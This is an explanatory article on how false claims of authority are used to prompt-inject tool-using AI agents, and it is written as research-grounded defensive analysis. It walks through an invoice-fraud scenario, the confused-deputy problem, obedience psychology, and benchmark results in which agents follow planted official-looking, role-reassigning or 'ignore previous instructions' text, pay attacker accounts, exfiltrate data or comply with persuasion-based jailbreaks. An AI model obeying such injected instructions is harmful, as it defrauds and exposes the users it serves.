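# Authority pretexting and repeat exploitation of tool-using AI agents

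## What are tool-using agents, prompt injection and authority pretexts?

An authority pretext is a false claim to hold official standing, or to be someone else, made to get another party to comply. Fraudsters have long used such claims on people, for example by posing as a bank's security team on the phone or emailing an accounts clerk in the finance director's name. The same claims now reach AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read email, browse websites, edit files and make payments for their users. An agent can encounter a false claim of authority in almost anything it reads, and it may act on the claim before anyone sees it.

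Security researchers study these attacks as a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes over a model's behaviour. Older work in psychology on why people obey someone who appears to be in charge is also relevant, as is work in criminology on why a burgled address is often burgled again.

For example, a company's bookkeeper might ask an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. While searching the mailbox for the invoice, the agent opens an email that names the finance department as its sender and gives a new bank account for the supplier. The email is actually from an attacker, who owns the account.

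### How an agent works

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. It becomes a tool-using agent when a surrounding program lets it act in steps by calling tools such as email, a browser, files or payments. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, sets out the cycle. A message at the start lists the available tools and the format for calling each one. The model writes a message addressed to one of them. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer conversation. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. In the invoice case, the agent searches the mailbox and gets a list of emails, opens one and gets its text, and then calls the payment tool.

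Developers are building agent tools quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share able to take actions as well as look things up.

Some agents also keep state between sessions, such as memory files, settings and scheduled tasks. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. So if an event on Monday changes how an agent behaves on Tuesday, it usually does so through something the agent stored or a conversation that is still open.

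The bookkeeper is one of the agent's principals, the parties whose instructions the agent should follow. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. Documents, search results and tool output are not principals. OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls the chain of command. Its own rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users', and tool output has no authority by default. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised edition on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He also notes that the new edition lists manipulation by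 third parties as a separate risk.

Under either company's rules, then, instructions in the finance email have no authority over the agent, but it is hard to get a model to apply that rule every time.

### Why planted text can work

Before a model processes a conversation, software converts every message into tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. The bookkeeper's request and the text of the email end up in one sequence of tokens. Each message carries a role label (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), which the application sets and the model cannot change. Developers train models to give more weight to some roles than to others, but because this behavior is learned, a model can fail to act on the label.

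*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat whatever a visitor types as data. A language model can't enforce that separation because it processes all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He bases this conclusion on how the models work, not on measurements, and it is compatible with large reductions in how often attacks succeed. He accepts that training, and marking outside content as data, make attacks harder.

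The term prompt injection dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person talking to the agent. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells a car dealer's sales assistant to disregard its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker can steer the agent away from what its principal wants without talking to it, by planting text in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

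*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), citing a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, defines indirect injection as outside instructions that influence an agent "beyond the authority granted to that content". This definition allows content to have some authority, and in practice much content does. A programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file, and OpenAI treats the request as implicitly granting authority to that file. An agent that ignored every instruction it found in a document would resist many of these attacks, but it would also do its job poorly.

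A compromise occurs when an agent carries out an attacker's instruction. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent performs the action the attacker wanted. If they send the fraudulent email in 200 test runs and the agent pays the wrong account in 30 of them, the rate is 15%. A run does not count as a successful attack if the agent instead asks the bookkeeper about the new account.

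### The confused deputy

The agent in the invoice case already has every permission it needs to make the payment, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into the bank. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate permissions on their behalf.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there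 and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler's code and the permission check were both correct. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the company, with no way to express which of the two it was using. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would then have had to supply his own permission to write to the billing file, which he didn't have.

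Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case with a modern agent. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that calls for a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance, but the read-only limit is lost in the handoff. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. The service can authenticate the calling agent, but it cannot detect that the payment originated in a stranger's email and went beyond what the user had authorised. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue for authorisation checks outside the model.

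The problem is worse for agents than for Hardy's compiler. The compiler followed fixed code, whereas a model's decision depends on the whole conversation and varies from run to run, so an email that fails once may succeed the next time. The bad request also arrives as ordinary prose in a document rather than as a file name in a known slot. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason, and advises builders to limit what the agent can do in case it is fooled.

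### Pretexting and the two kinds of authority

Unlike Hardy's customer, who did not lie about who he was, someone who uses pretexting invents a situation, and often an identity, to get people to hand over information or do something they would otherwise refuse to do. Pretexting is a form of social engineering, the security term for attacks that manipulate people. The term dates to 1974 and the FBI, whose investigators used the method themselves. It became a public scandal in the United States in 2006, when private investigators tracing press leaks for Hewlett-Packard were found to have obtained call records from phone companies by posing as the account holders. Congress made pretexting for telephone records a federal crime that December. In 2015 the network equipment maker Ubiquiti lost nearly $47 million after its accounting department received emails that appeared to come from a Hong Kong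 branch, with instructions to change payment details. The invoice example is the same fraud, except that the target is an AI agent instead of an accounting clerk.

An authority cue is any feature of a message that suggests a right to give instructions, such as a title, an official format or a named sender. Many injections have none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity with an instruction at the bottom, attributed to no one, to search the user's email for Social Security numbers. In another, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on the IT department's internal web page, which an attacker has altered to include turning off two-factor authentication. The page's official status makes the added instruction look legitimate, and the user really has told the agent to follow the page. In both cases, OpenAI wants the agent to stop and ask the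 user.

"Authority" also has two easily confused meanings: the right to give instructions and credibility as a source of facts. A weather service is a good authority on tomorrow's rain but has no right to cancel anyone's trip. Anthropic separates the two meanings for Claude, which may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool but should treat any instructions in it as information, not as commands.

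A rule about who may give instructions does not determine which facts the agent should believe. The invoice email might order the agent to pay a certain account, or it might only report that the supplier has changed banks. An agent that takes no orders from email could still lose the money in the second case, because the bookkeeper told it to pay the supplier and the email supplies the account number.

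Injected text can imitate several sources, and the role labels help with some of them more than others.

- The user. The email might contain a passage laid out as if the bookkeeper had typed a further request. The application labels the bookkeeper's real messages as user messages and the email as tool output, so the label contradicts the claim.
- The system or developer. The passage might resemble a notice from the company that built or runs the agent. The label contradicts this claim too, and Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.
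- An outside official or a colleague, such as a bank, a tax office or the finance department. No role label exists for the finance department. Its genuine emails also arrive as tool output, so the label is no help in telling a real one from a fake.
- A tool's own status message, for instance a report that the payment software has updated a supplier's record. Real status messages and the text that a tool fetches from outside can arrive under the same label, and an agent has good reason to believe the real ones.

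### What would settle the invoice case

The agent has the bookkeeper's request, which came in as a user message, and an email that came in through the mailbox tool. It may also have an older invoice with a different account number. It can see that the two numbers disagree and that a payment is hard to reverse.

The agent cannot tell from the text who wrote the email, because the finance department could have sent exactly the same words. It helps to have provenance, a record the system keeps of where a piece of text came from, which the text itself cannot alter. A mail server's log might show that the message came from outside the company, but the log would look normal if the attacker had broken into a real finance mailbox.

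Out-of-band verification, which means checking a request through a separate channel that the requester does not control, would settle the matter. Here, someone would call the supplier on a number already on file, not one from the email. Asking the bookkeeper to confirm helps mainly because it gives them a chance to make that call. If they approve the request after only glancing at the sender's name, they repeat the agent's mistake.

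### More vulnerable than to what, and easier to exploit than whom?

Testing whether agents are especially vulnerable to authority pretexts requires a comparison that changes only the claim of authority and keeps the agent, the task, the position of the planted text and the attacker's goal the same. For example, researchers could run the agent on two emails that give the same new bank account, one in the finance department's name and one with no claim of authority. If the agent pays the wrong account in 30 of 200 runs with the name and in 28 of 200 without it, the agent is vulnerable to injection in general and the name adds little. A third email that pleads urgency instead would show whether authority works better than other kinds of persuasion. Testing whether agents are more gullible than human clerks would require a separate comparison that gives both the same request.

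The claim that an agent is easier to exploit after a first compromise also needs a comparison, but comparing the success rate of later attacks with the average for all agents is misleading, because some agents may have been weaker from the start. Suppose ten agents face 20 attacks each and 30 of the 200 attacks succeed, an average of 15%. All 30 successes might come from two weak agents that are each compromised 15 times. Attacks on an agent that has already been compromised will then succeed about 75% of the time, five times the average rate, even though the first compromise changed nothing about the agent.

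The proper way to test whether a first compromise makes an agent more vulnerable is to run the same second attack on the compromised agent and on an uncompromised copy with the same model, tools and instructions. If both fail equally often, the first compromise only revealed an existing weakness, which criminologists call a flag explanation. If the copy fails less often, the first compromise raised the risk, which they call a boost explanation.

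Repeat exploitation here requires a new attack on the same agent after an earlier one succeeded. If the agent saves the false account number in its memory file and sends another payment to that account next month, the attacker has attacked only once. This is a persistent compromise, which the bookkeeper could stop by correcting the file.

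## Why does a claim of authority sway people and language models?

Psychologists measured the effect of authority on people decades before anyone tested it on a language model. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Stanley Milgram of Yale University told 40 men that they were taking part in research on memory. Each man read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time, from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards stopped answering. Whenever a participant hesitated, an experimenter in a grey technician's coat told him to go on. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 (65%) continued to the last switch.

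That experiment had no condition without an authority, so it can't show how much the experimenter's position mattered. Milgram tested this in later versions. When an apparent fellow volunteer gave the orders, 4 of 20 participants continued to the highest shock. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, 9 of 40 did.

Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons, he stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the version of the experiment that Burger copied, 79% of the people who passed that point had continued to the highest voltage. In Burger's basic condition, 28 of 40 participants (70%) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

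A hospital study that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966 comes closer to a pretext than Milgram's work, in which the experimenter really was running the experiment. A man telephoned 22 nurses who didn't know him, introduced himself as a doctor, and told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The researchers had invented the drug and placed it on the wards with a label that gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules did not allow doctors to order medication by telephone, but 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

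Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. Their caller ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and the nurses were free to talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it, even though the caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, which ought to have made the order more believable. Both samples are small, and the two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show whether the nurses' knowledge or their colleagues made the difference. But the 1977 result shows that a doctor's title over the telephone doesn't always get a dangerous order carried out.

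Fraudsters depend on the same response. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of the psychology behind such attacks, lists five principles of persuasion and describes authority as obeying a "pretense of authority" or doing an authority a favour. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, people in the United States reported losing $2.95 billion to imposter scams in 2024, including $789 million to people posing as government officials. These figures exclude unreported losses and most failed attempts, so they are a poor measure of how often a false title works.

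### Getting a model to do what it should refuse

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on language models that had no tools. They used the seven principles from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was part of the team. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, small models that now have newer successors. All three were set to reason before answering.

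The researchers asked the models for help making one of six regulated substances, a request that developers train models to refuse. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Another language model rated the answers, and its ratings correlated fairly well (about 0.73) with those of two human raters.

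Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the prompt appeals to | Control | With the principle | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | the standing of an expert or official | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | a related request already granted | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | praise or friendliness | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | a favour to be returned | 24% | 31% | 7 |
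| Scarcity | a closing opportunity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | what others commonly do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | a shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Each principle had its own control prompt, so the control rates differ and the figure to compare is the rise above control. The authority cue raised compliance by ten percentage points. With 9,000 conversations in each condition, that is a real effect, but the models would probably still have refused nearly nine in ten of the requests they refused without the cue. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded it.

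Commitment had by far the largest effect. The model first answered a milder question on a related subject and then received the real request, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. The control conversation had no earlier exchange, so some of the 36-point difference may come simply from having a related answer in the conversation. This result is relevant to escalation within an agent's session, although the model had no tools and had not been taken over by an attacker.

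The authority result is also weaker evidence about the invoice fraud than it might seem. The researchers count admired experts as authorities, as well as officials, and an expert has no particular right to give a model orders. The requests also came straight from the user, and the models should have refused them no matter who made them. Paying a supplier, by contrast, is a routine task that the agent has no reason to refuse unless it notices a problem with the account number.

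Reasoning gave only partial protection. The models sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning ("The user is trying to butter me up"), but the principles still raised compliance overall. In an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering, the principles raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Reasoning may partly explain the smaller rise in the new study, but the earlier study also used an easier request.

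### Believing a source

An attacker can also use authority to make a false statement believable, without asking the model to break any rule. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, measured this with trivia questions. They took questions that a model answered correctly, added a short note that credited a wrong answer to a verified source, and counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer. Seven of the eight models they tested switched on between 44.7% (GPT-5.4) and 87.5% (Grok-4.20) of the questions. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched on only 0.6%, so a language model need not behave this way.

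A note of any kind might distract a model, so Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording while keeping the question and the wrong answer the same. In all five models they tested, whose weights anyone can download, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and an attribution to a verified source changed the most. Two intermediate wordings fell in between, though not always in the expected order. Explaining the invoice case requires this kind of comparison, in which only the claim of authority changes. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) ran a similar test with medical questions and three smaller models, crediting wrong hints to people with different levels of expertise. Accuracy fell further as the supposed adviser's professional standing rose.

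Deference to a source seems to differ from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever their users assert. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who claimed to be an expert and was fairly sure of the same wrong answer. The source raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. For Grok-4.20 the figures were 79.6 and 0.8. The two effects were closer together in Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models.

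The comparison is flawed because "verified" sounds more certain than "fairly sure". In a further test on three open-weight models, the prompt attributed the same quoted claim to either a verified expert source or the user. The expert source still had the stronger effect, by 20 to 50 points.

Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts in which a source endorsed an answer and subtracted the average for prompts without an endorsement. The result is a direction, *v*, which captures how an endorsement shifts the activations. They computed another direction for endorsements by a user. If *h* is a model's activation and *v* has length one, the direction can be removed by replacing *h* with

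*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*,

which takes out the part of *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest alone.

Adding an authority direction to prompts that mentioned no source turned some correct answers into the wrong one. At the strongest setting, this happened to 59% of OLMo-3.1's correct answers, 33% of GPT-OSS's and 16% of Qwen3.5's. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

The evidence for two separate kinds of deference comes from removing each direction. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. GPT-OSS showed a similar split, but it was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. The two directions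 are also nearly the same in every model, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means identical). Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents whether an endorsement is present, and that a small remainder depends on who gave it. They treat this as an interpretation because their experiments do not isolate the shared part.

They also ran a stricter test that left the prompt unchanged and shifted the activations only along the contrast between source and user. Shifting a source's claim towards the user side closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two.

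Two of the five open-weight models don't fit this account. In Gemma 4, adding or removing the source direction had no reliable effect, even though the model readily followed false sources. In OLMo-2, removing a control direction worked as well as removing the source direction, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from that model. Joswin and colleagues likewise found that a direction averaged over many questions had little effect in their models. There may be no single direction that controls deference to authority in all models.

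Training an agent's model to stand up to its user may do nothing to stop it from believing a false source, such as the finance email's statement that the supplier has changed banks. When Kumar and Chopra put the false endorsement in a block of text formatted as a retrieved document, removing the source direction again reduced wrong answers, by about 20 to 31 points. They did not test whether an agent would act on such an answer.

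### Rank between models

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had language models talk to each other in roles of unequal rank. They tested six models on 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or police captain and lieutenant. In one experiment, one character tried to change the other's mind, and in another, one character asked for something that a model should refuse.

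The higher-ranking character did modestly better. Llama 3.1 8B persuaded its partner 26.6% of the time from the senior role and 20.5% from the junior one, while GPT-5 did so 18.2% and 15.7% of the time. Compliance with unsafe requests was lower throughout. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from a superior and 5.2% from a subordinate.

Smaller models showed the stronger bias in persuasion. The gap between senior and junior speakers was 6.1 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 1.6 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The evidence that smaller models are more biased is weaker for unsafe requests. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap there, 3.7 points, and the paper gives two figures for the larger Llama, 2.1 in its main results and 1.1 in its comparison of model sizes. Only the 2.1 figure would make the larger Llama as biased as the smaller one.

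Role-play also makes these results harder to interpret. A model told to play a teacher talking to the principal may defer because a teacher plausibly would, so its deference doesn't necessarily show that it is gullible as an assistant. When Vijjini and colleagues told the models to avoid the effect, GPT-5's persuasion rates fell to 1.8% and 1.6%, with almost no gap between the ranks, which supports this reading for GPT-5. The small open-weight models' persuasion rates stayed closer to their original levels. An agent reading email has usually been given neither a junior role to play nor a warning about rank.

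In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. When one copy was titled senior expert and team leader and the other junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model deferred in roughly three out of four trials whatever its title, and giving it the senior title did not make the stronger model defer more. The senior title had an effect only when the stronger model held it, mainly by making that model more likely to keep its own rating. A title's influence can therefore depend on which models are paired.

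### Where the deference comes from

One explanation is that models learn deference from human writing. Their training text contains many passages in which employees follow managers and patients take a doctor's advice, and a model trained to predict such text learns that people usually comply with authority. Meincke and colleagues consider this the most plausible account of their results. They add that people who rate a model's answers during later training tend to reward politeness and cooperation, which may strengthen the tendency to defer.

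Developers may also teach models to defer to claims of authority by accident. They train models to give system messages priority over user messages, partly as a defence against prompt injection. A model might then give the same priority to any text that sounds official, including text that only claims to be a system message.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as one for a long reply and one for a short reply. Some prompts had one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message. Others had both in the user's message but attributed them to sources of different status, such as a chief executive and an intern, or the journal *Nature* and a personal blog. These social cues had more influence on which instruction the models followed than the real system and user roles did. If deference to titles were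 only a side effect of training on roles, the roles should have had at least as much influence. The result therefore favours human text as the source of this deference, at least for job titles and prestige. It doesn't show how models respond to a forged system notice, where role training could still do harm.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied the same conflicts in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger set of 120,000 prompts. The activations that predicted which instruction would win lay in quite different directions for system-versus-user conflicts and for social conflicts, which is further evidence that the model handles the two separately. Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the answer. An instruction backed by majority opinion contributed at least as much as its rival in 71% of prompts, while a system message contributed at least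 as much as the user's instruction in only 6.5%. Majority opinion was the only social cue Zeng measured this way, so the result is only indirect evidence about authority.

Vijjini and colleagues compared versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B that had learned from example answers with versions that had also learned from preferences between answers. The extra stage made no significant difference to the effects of rank, and they conclude that those effects come mainly from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The comparison makes preference training an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show that pretraining is the cause, because both versions had also been trained on example answers. To show that, researchers would have to test a single model with the same authority cues after pretraining and after each later stage.

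Models may also defer to sources because doing so is usually right. Developers want a model to correct itself when a search turns up better information, and a model that never gave way to a source would be useless for research. Developers have also worked to make models agree less with users. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 barely respond to a mistaken user but respond strongly to a mistaken source, as one would expect if that work had succeeded and nobody had done the same for sources. This explanation remains a guess, because Kumar and Chopra could not inspect the internals of either model.

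### How far the human comparison goes

Meincke and colleagues call the models' responses "parahuman", meaning that they resemble human responses without implying human experience, but the resemblance is uneven. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a technique in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. In the original 1975 field experiment, this raised people's compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of the smaller requests when they came on their own, and with 65.8% when they followed a larger one that it had refused. The same sequence lowered compliance from 24.7% to 1.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% in GPT-5.6 Sol. The direction of the effect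 depended on model family, not size.

Human studies can suggest which cues to test on a model, but they can't predict the result. Similarly, Boots (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* that a disguise that fools people will not necessarily fool an AI agent. Boots treats authority as a possible influence to measure, without assuming that an agent feels trust or duty.

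The most obvious difference between people and models is that a model has nothing to fear, while a nurse who defies a doctor may get into trouble. Models should therefore be much harder to sway if people obey mainly from fear of punishment, but Milgram's participants had little to fear either. He had told them they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened, and they could have walked out. In his 1963 paper, he pointed instead to Yale's reputation, the apparent worth of the research and the sense of obligation that comes with having volunteered. A model could learn the outward pattern of such behaviour from text without any of the feelings behind it.

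A model also has less evidence of who is making a request than a person does. It can't see a face or a badge, and unless the surrounding program supplies a caller's number or a mail server's log, it has only the words of the message. Hofling's nurses were in much the same position, with only a stranger's voice and a title. The nurses who refused in 1977 couldn't see their caller either, but they knew the drug and could ask colleagues. The agent with the invoice may be able to make similar checks by comparing the account number with the supplier's old one and asking a bookkeeper before it pays.

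## Do official-looking injections succeed more often than other injections?

To test fairly whether looking official helps an injection succeed, researchers need to change only the claim of authority and keep the requested action, the injection's location and the agent's task the same. They also need to know whether the agent read the injection, so that they don't count an unread injection as one the agent resisted.

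The studies closest to this standard tested older models. In them, authority cues made injections more successful, but not clearly more so than other kinds of persuasion did. No comparable test seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence on those models is about a different problem, which is that they often obey ordinary requests from the user's friends and relatives, who have no right to instruct the agent.

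### Why the place and the request must match

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on teams of cooperating agents, using ten models. In one attack, which they call impersonation, they added a line to the user's request attributing it to an administrator or another trusted figure. In another, indirect injection, they planted instructions in material the agents read. When a lead agent directed the team, impersonation succeeded in 78% of cases on average and indirect injection in 27%. Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that agents give priority to instructions from apparent authorities.

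The gap may instead come from where each attack appeared. The impersonation was in the user's message, which developers train models to follow, while the injection was in material the agents read. Malicious instructions in the user's message that claimed no authority succeeded in 82% of cases, slightly more often than impersonation. When the agents handed work to one another without a leader, impersonation succeeded more often than these plain instructions, 82% to 68%. But the researchers wrote separate tasks for each attack, so the difference could come from the tasks.

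*VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) found that models on average followed the same instructions more often when they appeared in a tool's error messages than in its normal results, although two deployed coding tools resisted them.

### Changing only the wording

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, came closer to a fair test. Rashidi gave 20 office tasks, such as looking up the week's meetings or summarising a report, to a GPT-4o-mini ReAct agent, which alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The first tool's output contained an instruction to do something harmful, such as sending the data to an outsider. Rashidi wrote four versions of this instruction, all with the same harmful action and target.

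The agent obeyed a plain instruction in 5 of the 20 tasks (25%). It obeyed in 12 (60%) when the instruction looked like a system or compliance notice, in 11 (55%) when it presented the action as helpful to the user, and in 15 (75%) when it assigned the agent a new role.

Rashidi reports that no pairwise comparison was statistically significant, but tested only the pairs that include the authority wording. The paper uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Comparing authority with the plain instruction gave 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The largest gap was between the plain instruction and the assigned role, which Rashidi did not test. Applying Fisher's test to those results (5 of 20 and 15 of 20) gives about 0.004, which would remain significant after correcting for all six possible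 pairs, so wording did affect this model.

The evidence about authority itself is weaker. With only 20 tasks, the true advantage of the authority wording over the plain wording could be anything from almost nothing to more than 50 points. The authority texts also conveyed urgency and told the agent to override its earlier instructions, so any advantage may not be due to their official tone alone. They did no better than the helpful wording, which claimed no authority. The agent may have responded to being given any reason for the action.

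Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the authority wording. In 9 of the 20 tasks it called no tools and so never saw the text. In the other 11 it used at least one tool but did not carry out the instruction. Rashidi did not try the other wordings on this model.

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed authority cues rather than adding them. They tested five open-source web-browsing agents, all running GPT-4o, on web pages built for the study. One page was a customer survey that also asked for a bank card number. The agents took the harmful action 75.8% of the time on pages that invoked a trusted party, such as a government agency, a company or a known contact.

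The researchers then deleted words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from those pages and left the rest unchanged. The average success rate "dropped by 14.3%". This more likely means percentage points than a share of the original rate, because the researchers write other point differences with a percent sign. The agents still did what the attacker wanted on 61.5% of the pages if the drop is in points, or 65.0% if it is a share.

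The fall was largest, at 30.8%, for a program called Agent-E. Before the deletion, Agent-E justified one harmful step by citing the need to comply with government regulations. Afterwards, on the same task, it wrote that personal information should not be disclosed. This is good evidence that the word affected its decision in that case. But deleting a word can remove more than an authority cue. For example, removing the mention of a bank from a form may also remove the explanation for why a card number is needed.

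In another experiment, Wu and colleagues put harmful extra steps at the end of a course registration form. Some versions included text urging the agent to continue, and one did not. The agents completed the harmful steps 55.0% of the time without such text and 78.4% of the time with the most effective text, which described the steps as part of the registration. Much of the risk on that form therefore came from the agents' tendency to complete whatever a form asks for.

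An earlier benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 629 test cases in which an agent doing office, banking or travel tasks encounters an injection. *AgentDojo* compares four wordings using GPT-4o: an order to ignore previous instructions, a standard text from an older benchmark, a bare to-do item and an "important message" that claimed to come from the user. The important message clearly succeeded most often. It also differed from the others in length, tone and the explanation it gave, so its success can't be credited to the false identity alone.

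They then varied the names in that message. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it claimed to come from "the user", in 46.1% when it gave the user's real name and in 23.2% when it gave a wrong name. The correct name added only about two successes in 629 cases, while a wrong name halved the success rate. Every version claimed to come from the user, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that claim affected the success rate.

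### Authority against other kinds of persuasion

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared authority with other appeals on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They planted text meant to make an agent click through to an attacker's site, based on the same seven principles from Cialdini that Meincke and colleagues used on models without tools. Six models each faced 630 combinations of task and text, and the agents clicked in 948 of the 3,780 runs, or 25%.

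Korgul and colleagues report how many of the 948 successes came from each principle. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so dividing its successes by 540 gives its success rate. Wu and colleagues sorted their own attacks into five types that roughly correspond to five of the principles.

| Kind of appeal | Success rate, Wu and colleagues | Success rate, Korgul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authority or a trusted party | 75.8% | 24.1% |
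| Consistency, or a step that seems to continue the task | 76.0% | 31.5% |
| Social proof | 65.2% | 31.9% |
| Reward or reciprocity | 69.8% | 24.8% |
| Urgency or scarcity | 62.6% | 24.1% |
| Liking | not tested | 20.9% |
| Unity | not tested | 18.3% |

The two teams used different models, pages and definitions of success, so their overall rates differ greatly and only the order within each column is informative. Authority worked as well as the most effective appeal in Wu and colleagues' tests and was average in Korgul and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues report a rate of 67.5% for all attacks together, but their five rates average 69.9%, so small differences in that column deserve little weight.

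The ranking of appeals also changed with the agent. Appeals to trusted parties worked best against only one of Wu and colleagues' five programs, Agent-E. Urgency worked slightly better against Browser Use, as did rewards against Skyvern-AI. Among Korgul and colleagues' models, authority succeeded most often against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, while social proof and consistency succeeded most often against GPT-5. One model's weakness for official language may therefore not extend to all others.

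Neither team included a version with no appeal in this comparison, so neither set of rates measures how much an appeal to authority adds to a bare instruction. The appeals also differed in wording, and Meincke and colleagues found that the size of such effects depends heavily on wording.

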